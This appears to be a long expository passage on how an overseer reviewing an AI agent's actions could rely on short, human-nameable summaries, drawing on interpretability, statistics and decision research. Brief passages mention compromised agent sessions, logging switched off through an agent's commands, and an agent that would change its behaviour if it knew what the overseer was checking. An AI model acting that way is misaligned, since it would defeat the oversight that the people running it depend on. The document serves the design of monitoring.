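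When people agree on which passages are about deleting files, their agreement tests only the label. The feature might also be active on passages about closing accounts, and stay at zero when a deletion appears inside an unusual script. A better test is to give people the label and some new passages, ask them to predict where the feature will be active, and compare their predictions with its actual activity. Engineers can also force a feature's value up or down inside the network. Unlike correcting a fact on a form, this changes how the model computes its answer.

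A label can easily imply too much, as an older example shows. OpenAI found a single activation that tracked the sentiment of a text fairly well, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) would rather use a new word for such an activation, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out.

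A *newly coined word* has no shared use at first, but it can acquire one. Hewitt and colleagues mention "doomscroll" as a fairly precise new word and "vibe" as a vaguer one. Two people watching someone use a phone could probably agree on whether he was doomscrolling, but they would agree less about the vibe of the room. A word for H would have to pass a similar test, in which people learn it from example transcripts and are then checked for agreement on transcripts they haven't seen.

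### An experiment in naming

Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, searched for names of this kind in the decisions of American judges. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial in jail or at home, and by law the decision should depend on the defendant's risk. In the test data from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, judges jailed 23.3% of defendants. A neural network given only the defendants' mug shots learned to predict these decisions. Judges jailed defendants in the top quarter of its predictions 20.4 percentage points more often than those in the bottom quarter. The difference in jailing rates between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes was only 4.8 points.

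Ludwig and Mullainathan tested whether what researchers already knew about faces could explain the network's predictions. They collected each defendant's gender, age, race and skin tone, along with ratings of attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness. They also paid people to guess, from pairs of photographs, which defendant the judge had jailed, and the guesses were right 51.4% of the time. These characteristics, ratings and guesses together explained 22.3% of the variation in the network's predictions, and gender alone explained 19.5%.

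To name some of the rest, they needed pictures that differed in whatever affected the prediction and in little else. Two real faces differ in too many ways, so they trained another network to generate realistic mug shots, then changed a generated face step by step in the direction that most altered the predicted chance of jail. In one resulting pair, the predicted chances were 13% and 41%. The method worked in a trial run with age, which everyone has a word for. People picked the older face in 97.8% of pairs, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour.

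Then 54 people looked at 50 pairs of faces each, guessed which face had the higher predicted chance of jail, and learned the right answer after every guess. Their accuracy started close to chance and reached 67% after 30 pairs. When the researchers asked what differed between the faces, nearly 40% of the participants described grooming. Ludwig and Mullainathan had outsiders name the difference because they feared seeing their own ideas in the pictures. A separate group of 343 people rated 32,881 real mug shots for grooming on a nine-point scale, and the ratings correlated with the network's predictions.

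In a second round, the researchers trained a new predictor on pairs of defendants, one jailed and one released, who matched on grooming and skin tone. Faces generated with this predictor differed in other ways, and about 22% of the comments on them described a wide or full face, which the researchers labeled "heavy-faced". Judges released both well-groomed and heavy-faced defendants more often.

| Named features | Variation in the network's predictions explained |
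|---|---|
| Gender | 19.5% |
| All previously known features and people's guesses | 22.3% |
| "Well-groomed" | 2.5% |
| "Heavy-faced" | 3.8% |
| Both new names | 6.0% |
| Everything together | 27.3% |

The new names add about five percentage points to the share of variation in the network's prediction that the known features explain, leaving about 73% unexplained. Some of that may be noise, since the prediction can vary from face to face without tracking anything judges do. The judges' actual decisions are a better measure. All the named features and guesses together explain 2.2% of the variation in those decisions, and adding the network's prediction raises this to 3.9%, so they account for a little over half of the combined total. The procedure could run for more rounds, but Ludwig and Mullainathan stopped after two and don't know how many would be possible.

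"Well-groomed" passes most of the tests for a name. Anyone can judge it from the photograph without the network, and everyone knows that a shave or a haircut would change it. But two people's ratings of the same photograph correlate at only 0.14. For a yes-or-no entry like H, with independent errors, that correlation would mean that each person was right about 69% of the time, too rarely to help the overseer at c = 0.4. A majority of eleven such people would be right about 91% of the time, and Ludwig and Mullainathan averaged about eleven ratings per photograph in their test data. So a name can be reliable enough for a panel of raters but not for a single overseer who has a minute to decide.

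When the researchers asked fifteen staff members of a public defender's office and a legal aid society how judges decide, none mentioned any aspect of appearance except race. After looking at mug shots, a few brought up grooming and one mentioned something like a heavy face. In another experiment, the researchers randomly assigned charges and criminal records to generated faces, and people playing the judge were more likely to jail the less well-groomed or less heavy-faced versions. This doesn't establish that the two features sway real judges, but naming them lets a defence lawyer object that a client's untidy beard is no reason for jail. A lawyer could not have made that objection from the network's score alone.

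### Whether people can learn a machine's concepts

Both names came from ordinary English. Hewitt and colleagues argue that English will often not be enough, because people and machines divide up the world differently, and that people should coin new words for the machines' concepts. They discuss the objection that we already have all the words we need, since a longer description can always replace a new one. They accept that such a description may exist for any concept, but say it would be clumsy and hard to combine with other words, as if we had to describe a house each time instead of saying "house", "houseboat" or "courthouse". The objection carries some weight for an overseer's form, because an entry could come with a paragraph of definition, as long as people who read the paragraph agree on the value.

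Another objection is that larger models will come to share our concepts anyway. Hewitt and colleagues expect the opposite from systems that surpass people, because such systems may rely on distinctions nobody has drawn yet.

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added new words to the vocabulary of Gemma, a small language model from Google. Each word stood for a behaviour, such as flattery or very short answers. They trained only the numbers that represent the word, using examples of the behaviour, and left the rest of the model unchanged. Across seven behaviours, using the new word in a request closed on average 92% of the gap between Gemma's normal behaviour and the examples. The researchers then had Gemma describe each new word in English and used the description in place of the word. Long descriptions closed 83% of the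 gap, and the best single synonym closed 39%.

These results support much of the sceptics' case. For most of the behaviours, a description in existing words did about as well as the new word. The main exception was frequent use of the word "like", where the new word closed the whole gap and the description closed only 32% of it. But the researchers chose behaviours that already had English names, so the experiment can't show whether models have concepts that English can't express.

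Gemma produced "lack" as a synonym for the word trained on single-sentence answers. When the researchers prompted Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the median fell from 37 to 4. English speakers don't use "lack" to mean "brief", so a word can reliably control a model and still be useless as a name, because readers would not agree on what it refers to.

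Chess offers a more direct test of whether people can learn something new from a machine. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts as directions in the activations of AlphaZero's network. They compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with lines it had searched and rejected, and looked for a direction along which the chosen line scored at least as high as the rejected ones at every step. They kept a direction only if examples of it helped another program learn and it contained information missing from human games.

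Four of the world's best grandmasters, among them current and former world champions, then solved puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and solved new puzzles. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often the second time. In one position, AlphaZero moves its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board, while most strong players would use a rook to press the attack on the enemy king. AlphaZero's plan is slow, but it is the only one that keeps the advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as "roughly dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board" and admit that it is hard to label such concepts without oversimplifying them.

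The chess blog post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* doubts that the players learned much. It argues that strong players often know an idea and see it on the board but reject it because they miss a critical move several steps later. In one puzzle, AlphaZero first uses a bishop to provoke a small pawn move, which helps only in variations that a human could easily overlook. Weaker calculation explains why the grandmasters missed moves at first, but not why all four improved. They may have picked up a general feeling for AlphaZero's style rather than any particular concept, but it is hard to tell with four players and 36 to 48 puzzles each. Schut and colleagues present the result as a small-scale proof of concept.

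Researchers also disagree about how much of a chess network can be described in human terms. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that probes could recover many human concepts from the network, although it had never seen a human game. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network of grandmaster strength. They could read concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper ones. This fits the view that the network moves away from human concepts as it gets closer to choosing a move. But the deeper layers may still contain those concepts in a form that is harder to read, as with Sevetlidis's networks.

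*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) returns to a standard that the computer scientist Donald Michie set in 1988. A program achieves "ultra-strong" learning if it can teach people what it has learned and their performance measurably improves. The grandmasters' results meet that standard, at least on a small scale. Go may offer a much larger example. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that human players improved by breaking with traditional strategies after superhuman programs appeared.

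Schut's team measured how often the grandmasters found AlphaZero's moves, but a concept could be an entry in an overseer's summary only if the grandmasters agreed with each other on which positions contain it. An expert can learn to make better decisions from examples alone and still be unable to write down anything a developer could dispute. Few overseers will be as skilled at reading agent transcripts as a world champion is at chess.

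A new concept can also change the old ones. *Concept frustration* (2026) reports that machine-found concepts can make known human concepts relate to each other in ways that contradict their usual meanings, and that adding the missing concept to a model's list rearranges how the model represents the known ones. So if someone names H, the overseer should recheck the entries for D and B, since the model may now fill them in differently.

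## When a few numbers are enough

The number of heads summarises a million coin tosses as completely as it summarises three. For other data, a summary that keeps everything has to grow with the data. Statisticians have found the exact conditions under which a short sufficient summary exists in a few settings, starting with repeated observations of the same thing.

### Repeated observations

Suppose that n observations come independently from a distribution with an unknown parameter θ. The distribution belongs to an *exponential family* if its density has the form

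p(x | θ) = h(x) · exp( η(θ) · T(x) − A(θ) )

T(x) is a list of k numbers that depend on one observation, and η(θ) is a list of k weights for them. A(θ) makes the total probability 1, and h(x) does not involve θ. Multiplying the densities of n observations adds up their exponents, so the only link between θ and the data is through k totals:

T(x₁) + T(x₂) + … + T(xₙ)

These totals are sufficient by the factorisation criterion. For a coin, T(x) is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, so the total is the number of heads. For a normal distribution with unknown mean and spread, the sum of the measurements and the sum of their squares are enough, however many measurements there are.

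The *Pitman–Koopman–Darmois theorem* is the converse. If the densities are smooth and, as *Score Matched Neural Exponential Families for Likelihood-Free Inference* (2020) stresses, the range of possible observations does not depend on θ, then only exponential families have a sufficient statistic whose dimension stays fixed as data accumulate. For all other families, according to *Summary Statistics in Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2015), the dimension of any sufficient statistic grows with the sample. The statistic must also vary smoothly with the data, because otherwise several numbers could be packed into one dimension by alternating their digits.

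Outside the exponential families, a sufficient statistic may have to be as long as the data. This happens with Fisher's heavy-tailed distribution, now called the Cauchy distribution. Its density at x is proportional to 1/(1 + (x − θ)²), where θ is the centre. For n observations, the probability of the data is one over a polynomial in θ of degree 2n, whose roots are the complex numbers xⱼ ± i. Anyone who knows how the probability depends on θ can therefore work out every observation, and the smallest sufficient statistic is the full list of observations in sorted order. In large samples, though, the median alone keeps about 81% of the information about the centre.

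An overseer could run into the same problem. Suppose an unknown share q of an agent's sessions are compromised, and a detector scores each session. The overseer knows the density of the scores in normal sessions, f₀, and in compromised ones, f₁. The overall density is then (1 − q) · f₀(x) + q · f₁(x), which in general is not an exponential family in q, so no fixed number of totals keeps all the information the scores contain about q. But if the overseer rounds the scores into ten bands, the ten counts of sessions per band are sufficient for the rounded scores, because distributions over a fixed, finite set of values always form an exponential family. Only the rounding loses information, and narrower bands reduce the loss.

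The condition on the range of observations is easy to overlook. Suppose a bus runs exactly every θ minutes and passengers turn up at random, so their waits are spread evenly between 0 and θ. The probability density of n waits is 1/θⁿ if the longest wait is at most θ, and zero otherwise. The longest wait is therefore sufficient for any number of passengers, although these uniform distributions aren't an exponential family. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) points out that Jeffreys, a pioneer of Bayesian statistics, left out the condition when he presented the theorem, and that the uniform distribution is a counterexample to his version.

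*A New Look at the Classical Estimation Problem* (2026) suggests looking for a summary that works near a particular value of θ, rather than at every value. In any smooth family, one can calculate how fast the log-probability of the data changes with θ at that value. This derivative is a single total per parameter, but it may be a different function of the data at each value of θ. Someone who already knows θ approximately may therefore need only one number per parameter to refine the estimate, but without that knowledge they may need the whole sample.

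### A few directions in a long input

Most overseers have one long input, X, and want to forecast one outcome, Y. *Sufficient dimension reduction* is the search for a few weighted sums of X that are predictively sufficient. If X consists of p numbers and W is a table of weights with p rows and d columns, then WᵀX is a list of d weighted sums. These sums are predictively sufficient if Y is independent of X given WᵀX.

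Some W always satisfies this, because d can equal p and each "sum" can be a single input. The reduction is useful when d is much smaller than p. For example, if the probability of harm depends on a hundred measurements only through their average, one sum is enough.

The columns of W span a subspace, the set of all directions you can make by combining them. The *central subspace* is the overlap of all the subspaces that satisfy the condition, if that overlap also satisfies it. Nagler, Claeskens and Gijbels (2025) explain in *On dimension reduction in conditional dependence models* that the central subspace may not exist, but is unique if it does. It is guaranteed to exist if the possible inputs fill a convex region, which has no holes or dents.

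The guarantee fails for yes-or-no facts because their values do not fill a region. Suppose harm depended only on D and B. The sum D + 2B has the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 in the four possible cases, and D + 3B has the values 0, 1, 3 and 4. Either sum identifies the case, so either direction is sufficient by itself. But the two directions share only the zero vector, which keeps no information, so there is no central subspace. The same digit trick, with weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, would put any number of yes-or-no facts into one sum.

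An overseer who needs only the average outcome can look for the *central mean subspace*, the smallest subspace that keeps the conditional mean of Y. Suppose one weighted sum determines the average length of an outage and a different one determines how much the length varies around that average. The central subspace then has two dimensions and the central mean subspace has one. For a yes-or-no outcome, the mean is the probability of "yes", so the two subspaces are the same. Nagler and colleagues note that, in general, one can build the central subspace by combining the central mean subspaces of finitely many functions of Y, such as whether an outage lasts more than an hour or more than a day.

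### Sliced inverse regression

Ordinary regression estimates the average Y for each value of X, which takes an enormous number of cases when X has many dimensions. In 1991 Ker-Chau Li proposed turning the problem round and averaging X for each value of Y, which is only one number. His method, *sliced inverse regression*, has five steps:

1. Rescale the inputs so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 and no two are correlated.
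2. Sort the cases by Y and cut the sorted list into slices.
3. Average the rescaled inputs within each slice, which gives one point in p dimensions per slice.
4. Find the d directions in which these points are most spread out. They are the leading eigenvectors of Σ P(slice) · m · mᵀ, where m is the average for a slice.
5. Undo the rescaling.

For example, two independent inputs, X₁ and X₂, each have a standard normal distribution, and Y = X₁. Splitting the cases at the median of Y gives two slices, with an average input of (0.80, 0) in the upper half and (−0.80, 0) in the lower half. These averages differ only along X₁, so the method finds the right direction without assuming anything about the shape of the relationship between Y and X₁.

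Sliced inverse regression assumes that the inputs meet the *linearity condition*. Given the relevant sums WᵀX, the expected value of every input must be a linear function of those sums. The slice averages then stay inside the central subspace, apart from the rescaling. *Sufficient Dimension Reduction via Generalized Stein's Lemma* (Tian, 2026) notes that the condition holds for normal and other elliptically symmetric distributions, but often fails for inputs that are skewed or have several peaks. Suppose Y = X₁ again, but X₂ is X₁² plus some noise. The slices with the highest and lowest Y both have a high average X₂, and the middle slices have a low one. Sliced inverse regression then returns X₂ as a second relevant direction, although X₂ adds no information about Y once X₁ is known.

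The method can also miss a direction entirely. Suppose the two inputs are again independent and Y = X₁². The upper slice now contains the cases with X₁ far from zero on either side, and the lower slice those with X₁ near zero. Both averages are (0, 0), so the method finds nothing, even though X₁ determines Y completely. But the variance of X₁ is 1.86 in the upper slice and 0.14 in the lower one, while the variance of X₂ is 1 in both. *Sliced average variance estimation*, also from 1991, uses such differences in variance. *Sufficient Dimension Reduction via Inverse Conditional Mean or Variance Independence* (Liu, Zhang and Li, 2026) develops new methods based on averages and on variances that also work with several outcomes at once. The variance versions still need the linearity condition, along with another condition on the variances of the inputs.

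If an overseer's only outcome is "harm" or "no harm", sliced inverse regression has only two slices. Their averages always lie on one line through the origin, so the method can find at most one direction, however many matter.

### Neural networks as a method of reduction

Xu and Yu (2025), in *Neural Networks Perform Sufficient Dimension Reduction*, avoid conditions such as linearity by training a neural network whose first layer computes only d weighted sums of the input. The later layers can compute any function of those sums but receive nothing else from the input. Xu and Yu prove that if such a network minimises the average squared error and its later layers are large enough, the first layer spans the central mean subspace. The subspace estimated from a finite sample converges to the right one as the sample grows. The proof requires d to be known and the mean to vary continuously with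 the sums. It also requires every wrong subspace to give measurably worse predictions than the right one, since otherwise minimising the error might not select the right one.

They compared the network with older methods on simulated data where they knew the true subspace. The table gives the average distance between the estimated and true subspaces, where 0 is a perfect match and the worst possible values for the three tasks are 1.41, 2 and 2.45.

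| Method | Y = X₁⁴ plus noise; 300 cases, 30 inputs | Logarithmic function with heavy noise; 200 cases, 10 inputs | Function with a sudden jump; 1,000 cases, 6 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.120 | 1.197 | 0.075 |
| Minimum average variance estimation | 0.130 | 1.187 | 0.924 |
| Sliced average variance estimation | 0.337 | 0.367 | 1.678 |
| Sliced inverse regression | 0.900 | 0.830 | 1.652 |

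Sliced inverse regression has trouble with X₁⁴ for the same reason as with X₁². The network was by far the best at the function with a jump, which depends on three weighted sums, but one of the oldest methods beat it easily when the data were few and noisy. All the methods also had the advantage of being given d, which an overseer would first have to test for.

Tian's new method is for small samples with several outcomes. It multiplies each outcome by a measure of how steeply the density of the inputs falls off in each direction, then averages over the cases. This gives the outcome's average slope, which lies in the central subspace without any linearity condition. For Y = X₁² alone, the slopes on the two sides of zero cancel, and this method would find nothing either. Adding a second outcome that rises steadily with X₁ would reveal the direction, so the method relies on the outcomes being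 diverse enough. An overseer who records several kinds of harm, such as lost data, downtime and cost, therefore gives the method more chances to find a relevant direction than one who records a single yes or no.

### Directions without names

The data determine the subspace spanned by the weight vectors, but none of these methods determines the individual weighted sums. If two sums u and v are sufficient, so are u + v and u − v, because you can compute either pair from the other. More generally, multiplying W by any invertible d × d matrix doesn't change what information the summary keeps.

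This freedom sometimes helps. Suppose a method returns "files deleted plus files created" and "files deleted minus files created". An analyst can replace these with the number of files deleted and the number created, which are easier to check. But there may be no good choice of axes. An analyst can only rescale or reverse a single direction, so if it combines thousands of small weights on a network's activations, it will still combine thousands of weights afterwards. With more directions, the analyst can try more combinations, but nothing guarantees that any of them corresponds to a property people could recognise.

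Even if every input has a name, a few directions may involve many facts. The average of a hundred named measurements is one number that anyone can recompute, but a developer who disputes it may have to check all hundred. For the summary to depend on only a few facts, most of the weights must be zero. This is a separate condition on how the outcome depends on the input, and a small central subspace does not imply it.

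### The facts that can change a plan

The central subspace keeps everything relevant to a forecast, but a decision may need fewer directions. For one large class of decisions, linear programs, there is an exact account of which directions are needed. In a *linear program*, a planner chooses amounts that satisfy linear constraints and minimize the total cost, which is the sum of each amount times its unit cost. Routing, scheduling and resource allocation problems often take this form. Here X is the list of unit costs, which the planner does not know exactly, and an action a is a plan with total cost aᵀX. A summary consists of a few measurements, each a weighted sum of the unit costs.

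Bennouna, Bennouna and colleagues (2025), in *What Data Enables Optimal Decisions?*, study which measurements always reveal the best plan, given a set of cost lists that the planner considers possible. Their answer uses the differences between plans that are each best for at least one possible cost list. If the possible costs form an open convex set, the measurements are sufficient exactly when every such difference is a combination of the measurements. If any difference is not, two possible cost lists give the same measurements but have different best plans.

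For example, a driver going to a hospital has to cross a bridge and then choose one of three routes.

| Road | Possible time in minutes |
|---|---|
| Bridge | 10 to 30 |
| North road | 20 to 30 |
| South road | 22 to 28 |
| Motorway | 45 to 60 |

The motorway is never the fastest, so only the north and south roads can be best. The driver can choose between them with one number, the time on the north road minus the time on the south road. The time on the bridge is the most uncertain, but it doesn't affect the choice and would only be needed to forecast the arrival time. If the motorway could take as little as 25 minutes, the driver would need a second number, such as the time on the north road minus the time on the motorway.

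Ye, Amin and Özdağlar (2026), in *Learning Decision-Sufficient Representations for Linear Optimization*, call the number of independent differences the *decision-relevant dimension*, d*. It is 1 in the first version of the example and 2 in the second. If the driver can only look up roads one at a time, she needs two measurements in the first version and three in the second, because each difference involves two roads. The axes are easier to name here than in a central subspace, because plans usually have names and people can check "how much longer the north road takes".

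The number of facts a decision needs depends on the task and on what is already known. Bennouna and colleagues consider an employer who will hire 20 of 100 candidates and must choose in advance whom to interview. The employer can roughly predict each candidate's value from grades and experience. As the predictions become less certain, the interviews needed rise from 8 to 24, 31 and 52. Interviewing obviously strong or weak candidates would not change who is hired. If the employer can also hire at most eight people from each of several experience groups, the numbers are 8, 28, 43 and 70, even though this rule leaves fewer possible choices. *Data Informativeness in Linear Optimization under Uncertainty* (Bennouna, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), a longer version of the work, uses the example of planning a subway line on a real street map. When the cost estimates may be off by 7%, only the streets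 that form a loop between the best route and its closest rivals need a survey, but at 99%, nearly every street does.

Finding out which facts matter can be very hard. Ye and colleagues prove that computing d* is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no algorithm can do it quickly in every case. Their proof uses route problems in which road lengths can change within a shared budget, which already makes it hard to tell whether a particular road could ever be on a shortest route. They also show that deciding whether the planner needs any measurements at all is coNP-hard. A short sufficient summary may therefore exist even if no one can find it or confirm that it is sufficient.

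These are worst cases, and typical ones can be much easier. Ye and colleagues require the measurements to determine the best plan only for costs that actually occur. Under a standard technical condition on the plans, they can efficiently find a sufficient set of at most d* measurements for each case. They then collect the useful measurements from n past cases. The chance that this collection fails to determine the best plan in a new case is at most about d*/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. With five relevant directions and 1,000 past cases, that is roughly half a per cent. The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones.

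### Noisy outcomes and simple models

*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2022) gives a more general reason to expect that short summaries will often be enough. It studies the *Rashomon set*, which contains all the models in a class that perform almost as well as the best one. If the set is large, it probably includes a simple model, which can be used with little loss of accuracy.

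*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), by Semenova, Chen and colleagues, explains why many real datasets should have large Rashomon sets. When outcomes are noisy, complex models fit the noise in the training data and do worse on new data. Analysts notice this in validation and move to a simpler class of models, in which a larger share are nearly as good as the best. A follow-up by Boner, Chen and colleagues, *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning* (2024), proves that several kinds of noise act like a penalty on complexity for decision trees and linear models. It also shows that noise increases the number of features good enough to use.

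In the approval example, suppose that noise makes a random quarter of the records of harm wrong. Among deletions without a backup, the recorded rates of harm are then 0.40 and 0.60 instead of 0.30 and 0.70. Establishing that the two groups differ takes about four and a half times as many cases, so a model trained on a small sample may do better by ignoring H. The apparent benefit of H also shrinks. At c = 0.5, the regret of (D, B) calculated from the records is 0.0125, half its true value of 0.025.

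The second effect should worry an overseer, because a simple model that matches a complex one on badly labelled data may be much worse at preventing actual harm. If harm itself were less predictable, with true probabilities of 0.40 and 0.60, the shorter summary really would lose only half as much. But if the errors are in the records, the agent's actions are just as harmful as before, and an overseer who drops H still loses 0.025.

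Noise does not guarantee that a good simple model exists. It makes weak signals less useful, but an outcome may still depend on many facts in a way that no shorter list of them can approximate.

### When every fact matters

The extreme case is *parity*. There are n named yes-or-no facts, each independently true with probability 1/2, and Y is 1 if an odd number of them are true. Knowing all the facts determines Y, but knowing all but one is no better than knowing none, because the missing fact is equally likely to make the total odd or even. Any shorter list of the facts is therefore useless for predicting Y, and this remains true if noise is added to Y.

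Methods that examine the facts one at a time find nothing. Soale (2026), in *Sufficient Dimension Reduction with Multimodal Predictor Objects*, uses the version with two facts to warn that one fact can be independent of the outcome and still, together with the other, determine it completely. Sliced inverse regression fails in the same way, because each fact is true half the time whether Y = 1 or Y = 0.

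The parity itself is a one-bit sufficient summary with a clear definition. But to check it, a person has to check every fact, and small errors add up. If people record each fact correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, they get the parity of 20 facts right 83% of the time and the parity of 100 facts right only 57% of the time.

People can avoid this problem by observing the combined result directly. Suppose each of an agent's commands may flip the switch that turns logging on. The final state depends on whether the number of flips is odd or even, so an overseer who has only the transcript needs to know about every flip. If the overseer can look at the switch, "logging is on" is enough, and anyone can verify it. Whether a task has a short summary in human terms can therefore depend on what people can inspect as well as on what the transcript contains.

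A different obstacle arises when the writer of the summary doesn't know what the reader needs. Suppose a transcript settles n independent yes-or-no facts, but only one matters for the decision, and the overseer knows which one but the writer doesn't. This is the *INDEX problem* in communication complexity, the study of how many bits people must exchange to work something out together.

A counting argument shows how long the summary has to be. A summary of m bits contains at most m bits of information about the facts. Since the facts are independent, the information it contains about each of them adds up to no more than this total. If the overseer is to be wrong with probability at most e, whichever fact turns out to matter, the summary must contain at least 1 − h(e) bits about each fact, where

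h(e) = −e · log₂ e − (1 − e) · log₂(1 − e)

So m must be at least n · (1 − h(e)). For 100 facts, a summary that never misleads the overseer needs 100 bits, and one that misleads a tenth of the time still needs at least 54. Every fact has a name and is easy to check. Each possible overseer would need only one bit, so the summary is long only because it has to serve all of them.

If the overseer can ask a question, eight bits are enough, seven to specify which of the 100 facts matters and one for the answer. But an overseer may have a good reason not to ask, for example if the agent under review writes the summary and would behave differently if it knew what the overseer was checking. The overseer can then ask someone else who has the transcript, or read a summary long enough to answer any of the questions. That summary can be shorter if the facts are strongly correlated, because each one is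 evidence about the others.

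## How to test whether a summary loses anything

We can calculate the regret of (D, B) in the approval example only because the table gives the true probability of harm in every case. A real overseer has no such table, so she has to use the summary, past transcripts and a record of what happened each time to work out whether the summary leaves out anything useful.

Statisticians treat this as a *hypothesis test*. It starts from a *null hypothesis*, here usually that the summary loses nothing. The *p-value* is the probability of getting data at least as far from the null hypothesis as the real data if that hypothesis is true. A test at the 5% level rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05, so if the summary loses nothing, the risk of a false alarm is at most 5%. The *power* of a test is the probability that it rejects a false null hypothesis.

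A rejection is evidence that the summary loses something, but a non-rejection is much harder to interpret. The summary may be sufficient, there may have been too few cases, or the test may have been insensitive to the kind of pattern the summary leaves out.

### Shuffling cases that have the same summary

Testing is simplest when the summary has only a few possible values, as it does with a short list of yes-or-no facts. The null hypothesis is that Y is independent of X given T. If T is a set of concepts, this means that the set is *complete* for the task, or I(Y; X | T) = 0. The test has four steps:

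1. Compute a score from each transcript, such as a danger rating from a network trained on other cases.
2. Group the cases by their summary and measure how well the score matches the outcomes within the groups.
3. Shuffle the outcomes within each group and measure the match again. Repeat this a thousand times.
4. Take the share of shuffled datasets that match at least as well as the real one. This is the p-value.

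Under the null hypothesis, cases with the same summary have the same probability of harm, so shuffling outcomes among them makes no systematic difference. The test's false-alarm rate is therefore correct for any score and any number of cases, though a bad score reduces its power to detect lost information.

In the approval example, if the score equals H, the test would have 80% power with about 40 deletions without a backup, or 160 cases in all. If the score were unrelated to H, the test would find nothing even with a million cases. The test also fails when the summary is so long that most cases are alone in their group, which leaves nothing to shuffle.

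### What doctors know that a score leaves out

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine et al., 2023) used the same idea to test whether experts have information that a summary lacks. Patients who arrive at an emergency room with bleeding in the digestive tract get a Glasgow-Blatchford score, a point total based on nine features, including sex, blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. Doctors can learn more by talking to the patient. For example, they can ask about blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely but aren't included in the score.

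The data covered 3,617 patients at three hospitals. An outcome counted as bad if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to come back within 30 days. The doctors hospitalised 86% of patients, though only about 42% had a bad outcome, so they were right 55% of the time. A rule that admits everyone with a score above 7 was right 79% of the time, but it would have sent home 27% of the patients who had a bad outcome, while the doctors sent home about 1% of them.

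The null hypothesis is that, for patients with the same nine features, the doctor's decision is unrelated to the outcome. Alur and colleagues paired patients whose features were as similar as possible, then swapped the two decisions in each pair with probability one half. They made 1,000 datasets this way and counted how often the swapped decisions fitted the outcomes at least as well as the real ones.

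A swap makes a difference only if the doctors hospitalised only one patient of the pair and only one had a bad outcome. This was true of 70 of the 1,808 pairs. The doctors had hospitalised the patient with the bad outcome in 66 of them and the other patient in 4, which gives a p-value below 0.001. Some of the 1,808 pairs were not exact matches, but the 1,000 closest pairs all were, and among those the doctors had hospitalised the patient with the bad outcome in 42 pairs and the other patient in 2. So the doctors had useful information that the nine features lack, although a simple rule based on the score was more accurate than they were.

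With only the 100 closest pairs, the count was 5 to 1 and the p-value was 0.061. The doctors had the same information as before, but a test at the 5% level would have missed it.

If the test had found nothing with all the pairs, it would have shown at most that these doctors didn't use any further information, not that there was none. The test also assumes that the decision does not affect the outcome, which is doubtful here because only a patient in hospital can have an urgent procedure there. Alur and colleagues argue that this problem is small, since a different specialist decides on the procedure and the data include patients who came back. The problem would be much worse for someone overseeing an agent, because refusing an action prevents the harm it would have caused.

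Exact matches are rare when there are many features or they are continuous. Near matches are good enough if the experts treat similar cases similarly, but the false-alarm rate can rise as the pairs get less alike.

### Why continuous summaries are harder to test

If the summary is a continuous number, such as a danger score, hardly any two cases share the same value. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that this makes a fully general test impossible. If a test has a false-alarm rate of at most 5% for every continuous distribution in which Y is independent of X given T, it also rejects independence at most 5% of the time for every distribution in which they are dependent, so it does no better than ignoring the data and rejecting at random one time in twenty. This holds for any number of cases, even if all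 the variables are bounded.

The proof uses a version of the digit trick that packs two numbers into one. For any distribution in which X adds information about Y, we can round X and write its digits at the far end of the digits of T. The new summary is almost the same number as the old one, but X can no longer add anything, because the summary already contains it. If the extra digits are far enough along, a sample from the new distribution looks practically the same as one from the old. A test that usually rejects for the old distribution will then usually reject for the new one too, where a rejection is a false alarm.

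A usable test needs an assumption that rules out scores with a transcript hidden in their later digits, and several such assumptions are available. Nobody expects a real danger score to be like this. Shah and Peters point out that the theorem doesn't apply when the summary has few values, and we can then test each group of cases with the same value separately. This is an advantage of short lists of named facts over scores.

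A *conditional randomisation test* needs a known distribution of X given T. For each case, we draw a new X from that distribution, using the case's summary, and measure how well the invented inputs match the outcomes. We repeat this many times, and the p-value is the share of invented datasets that match at least as well as the real one. In the approval example, we would replace H with the toss of a fair coin. The false-alarm rate is correct for any number of cases, but only if the distribution is right, which is plausible if an experimenter assigned the feature at random. For whole transcripts, we would need a model that can write realistic transcripts to fit a given summary, and the test could reject the summary merely because the invented transcripts are unrealistic.

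Shah and Peters proposed the *generalised covariance measure*, which needs only two reasonably good regressions. Let x be a number computed from the transcript, such as a danger rating.

1. Predict x from T, and predict Y from T.
2. For each case, multiply the two prediction errors: R = (x − predicted x) · (y − predicted y).
3. Calculate G = √n · (average of R) / (standard deviation of R).
4. Reject if G is further from zero than chance would explain, which at the 5% level means above 1.96 or below −1.96.

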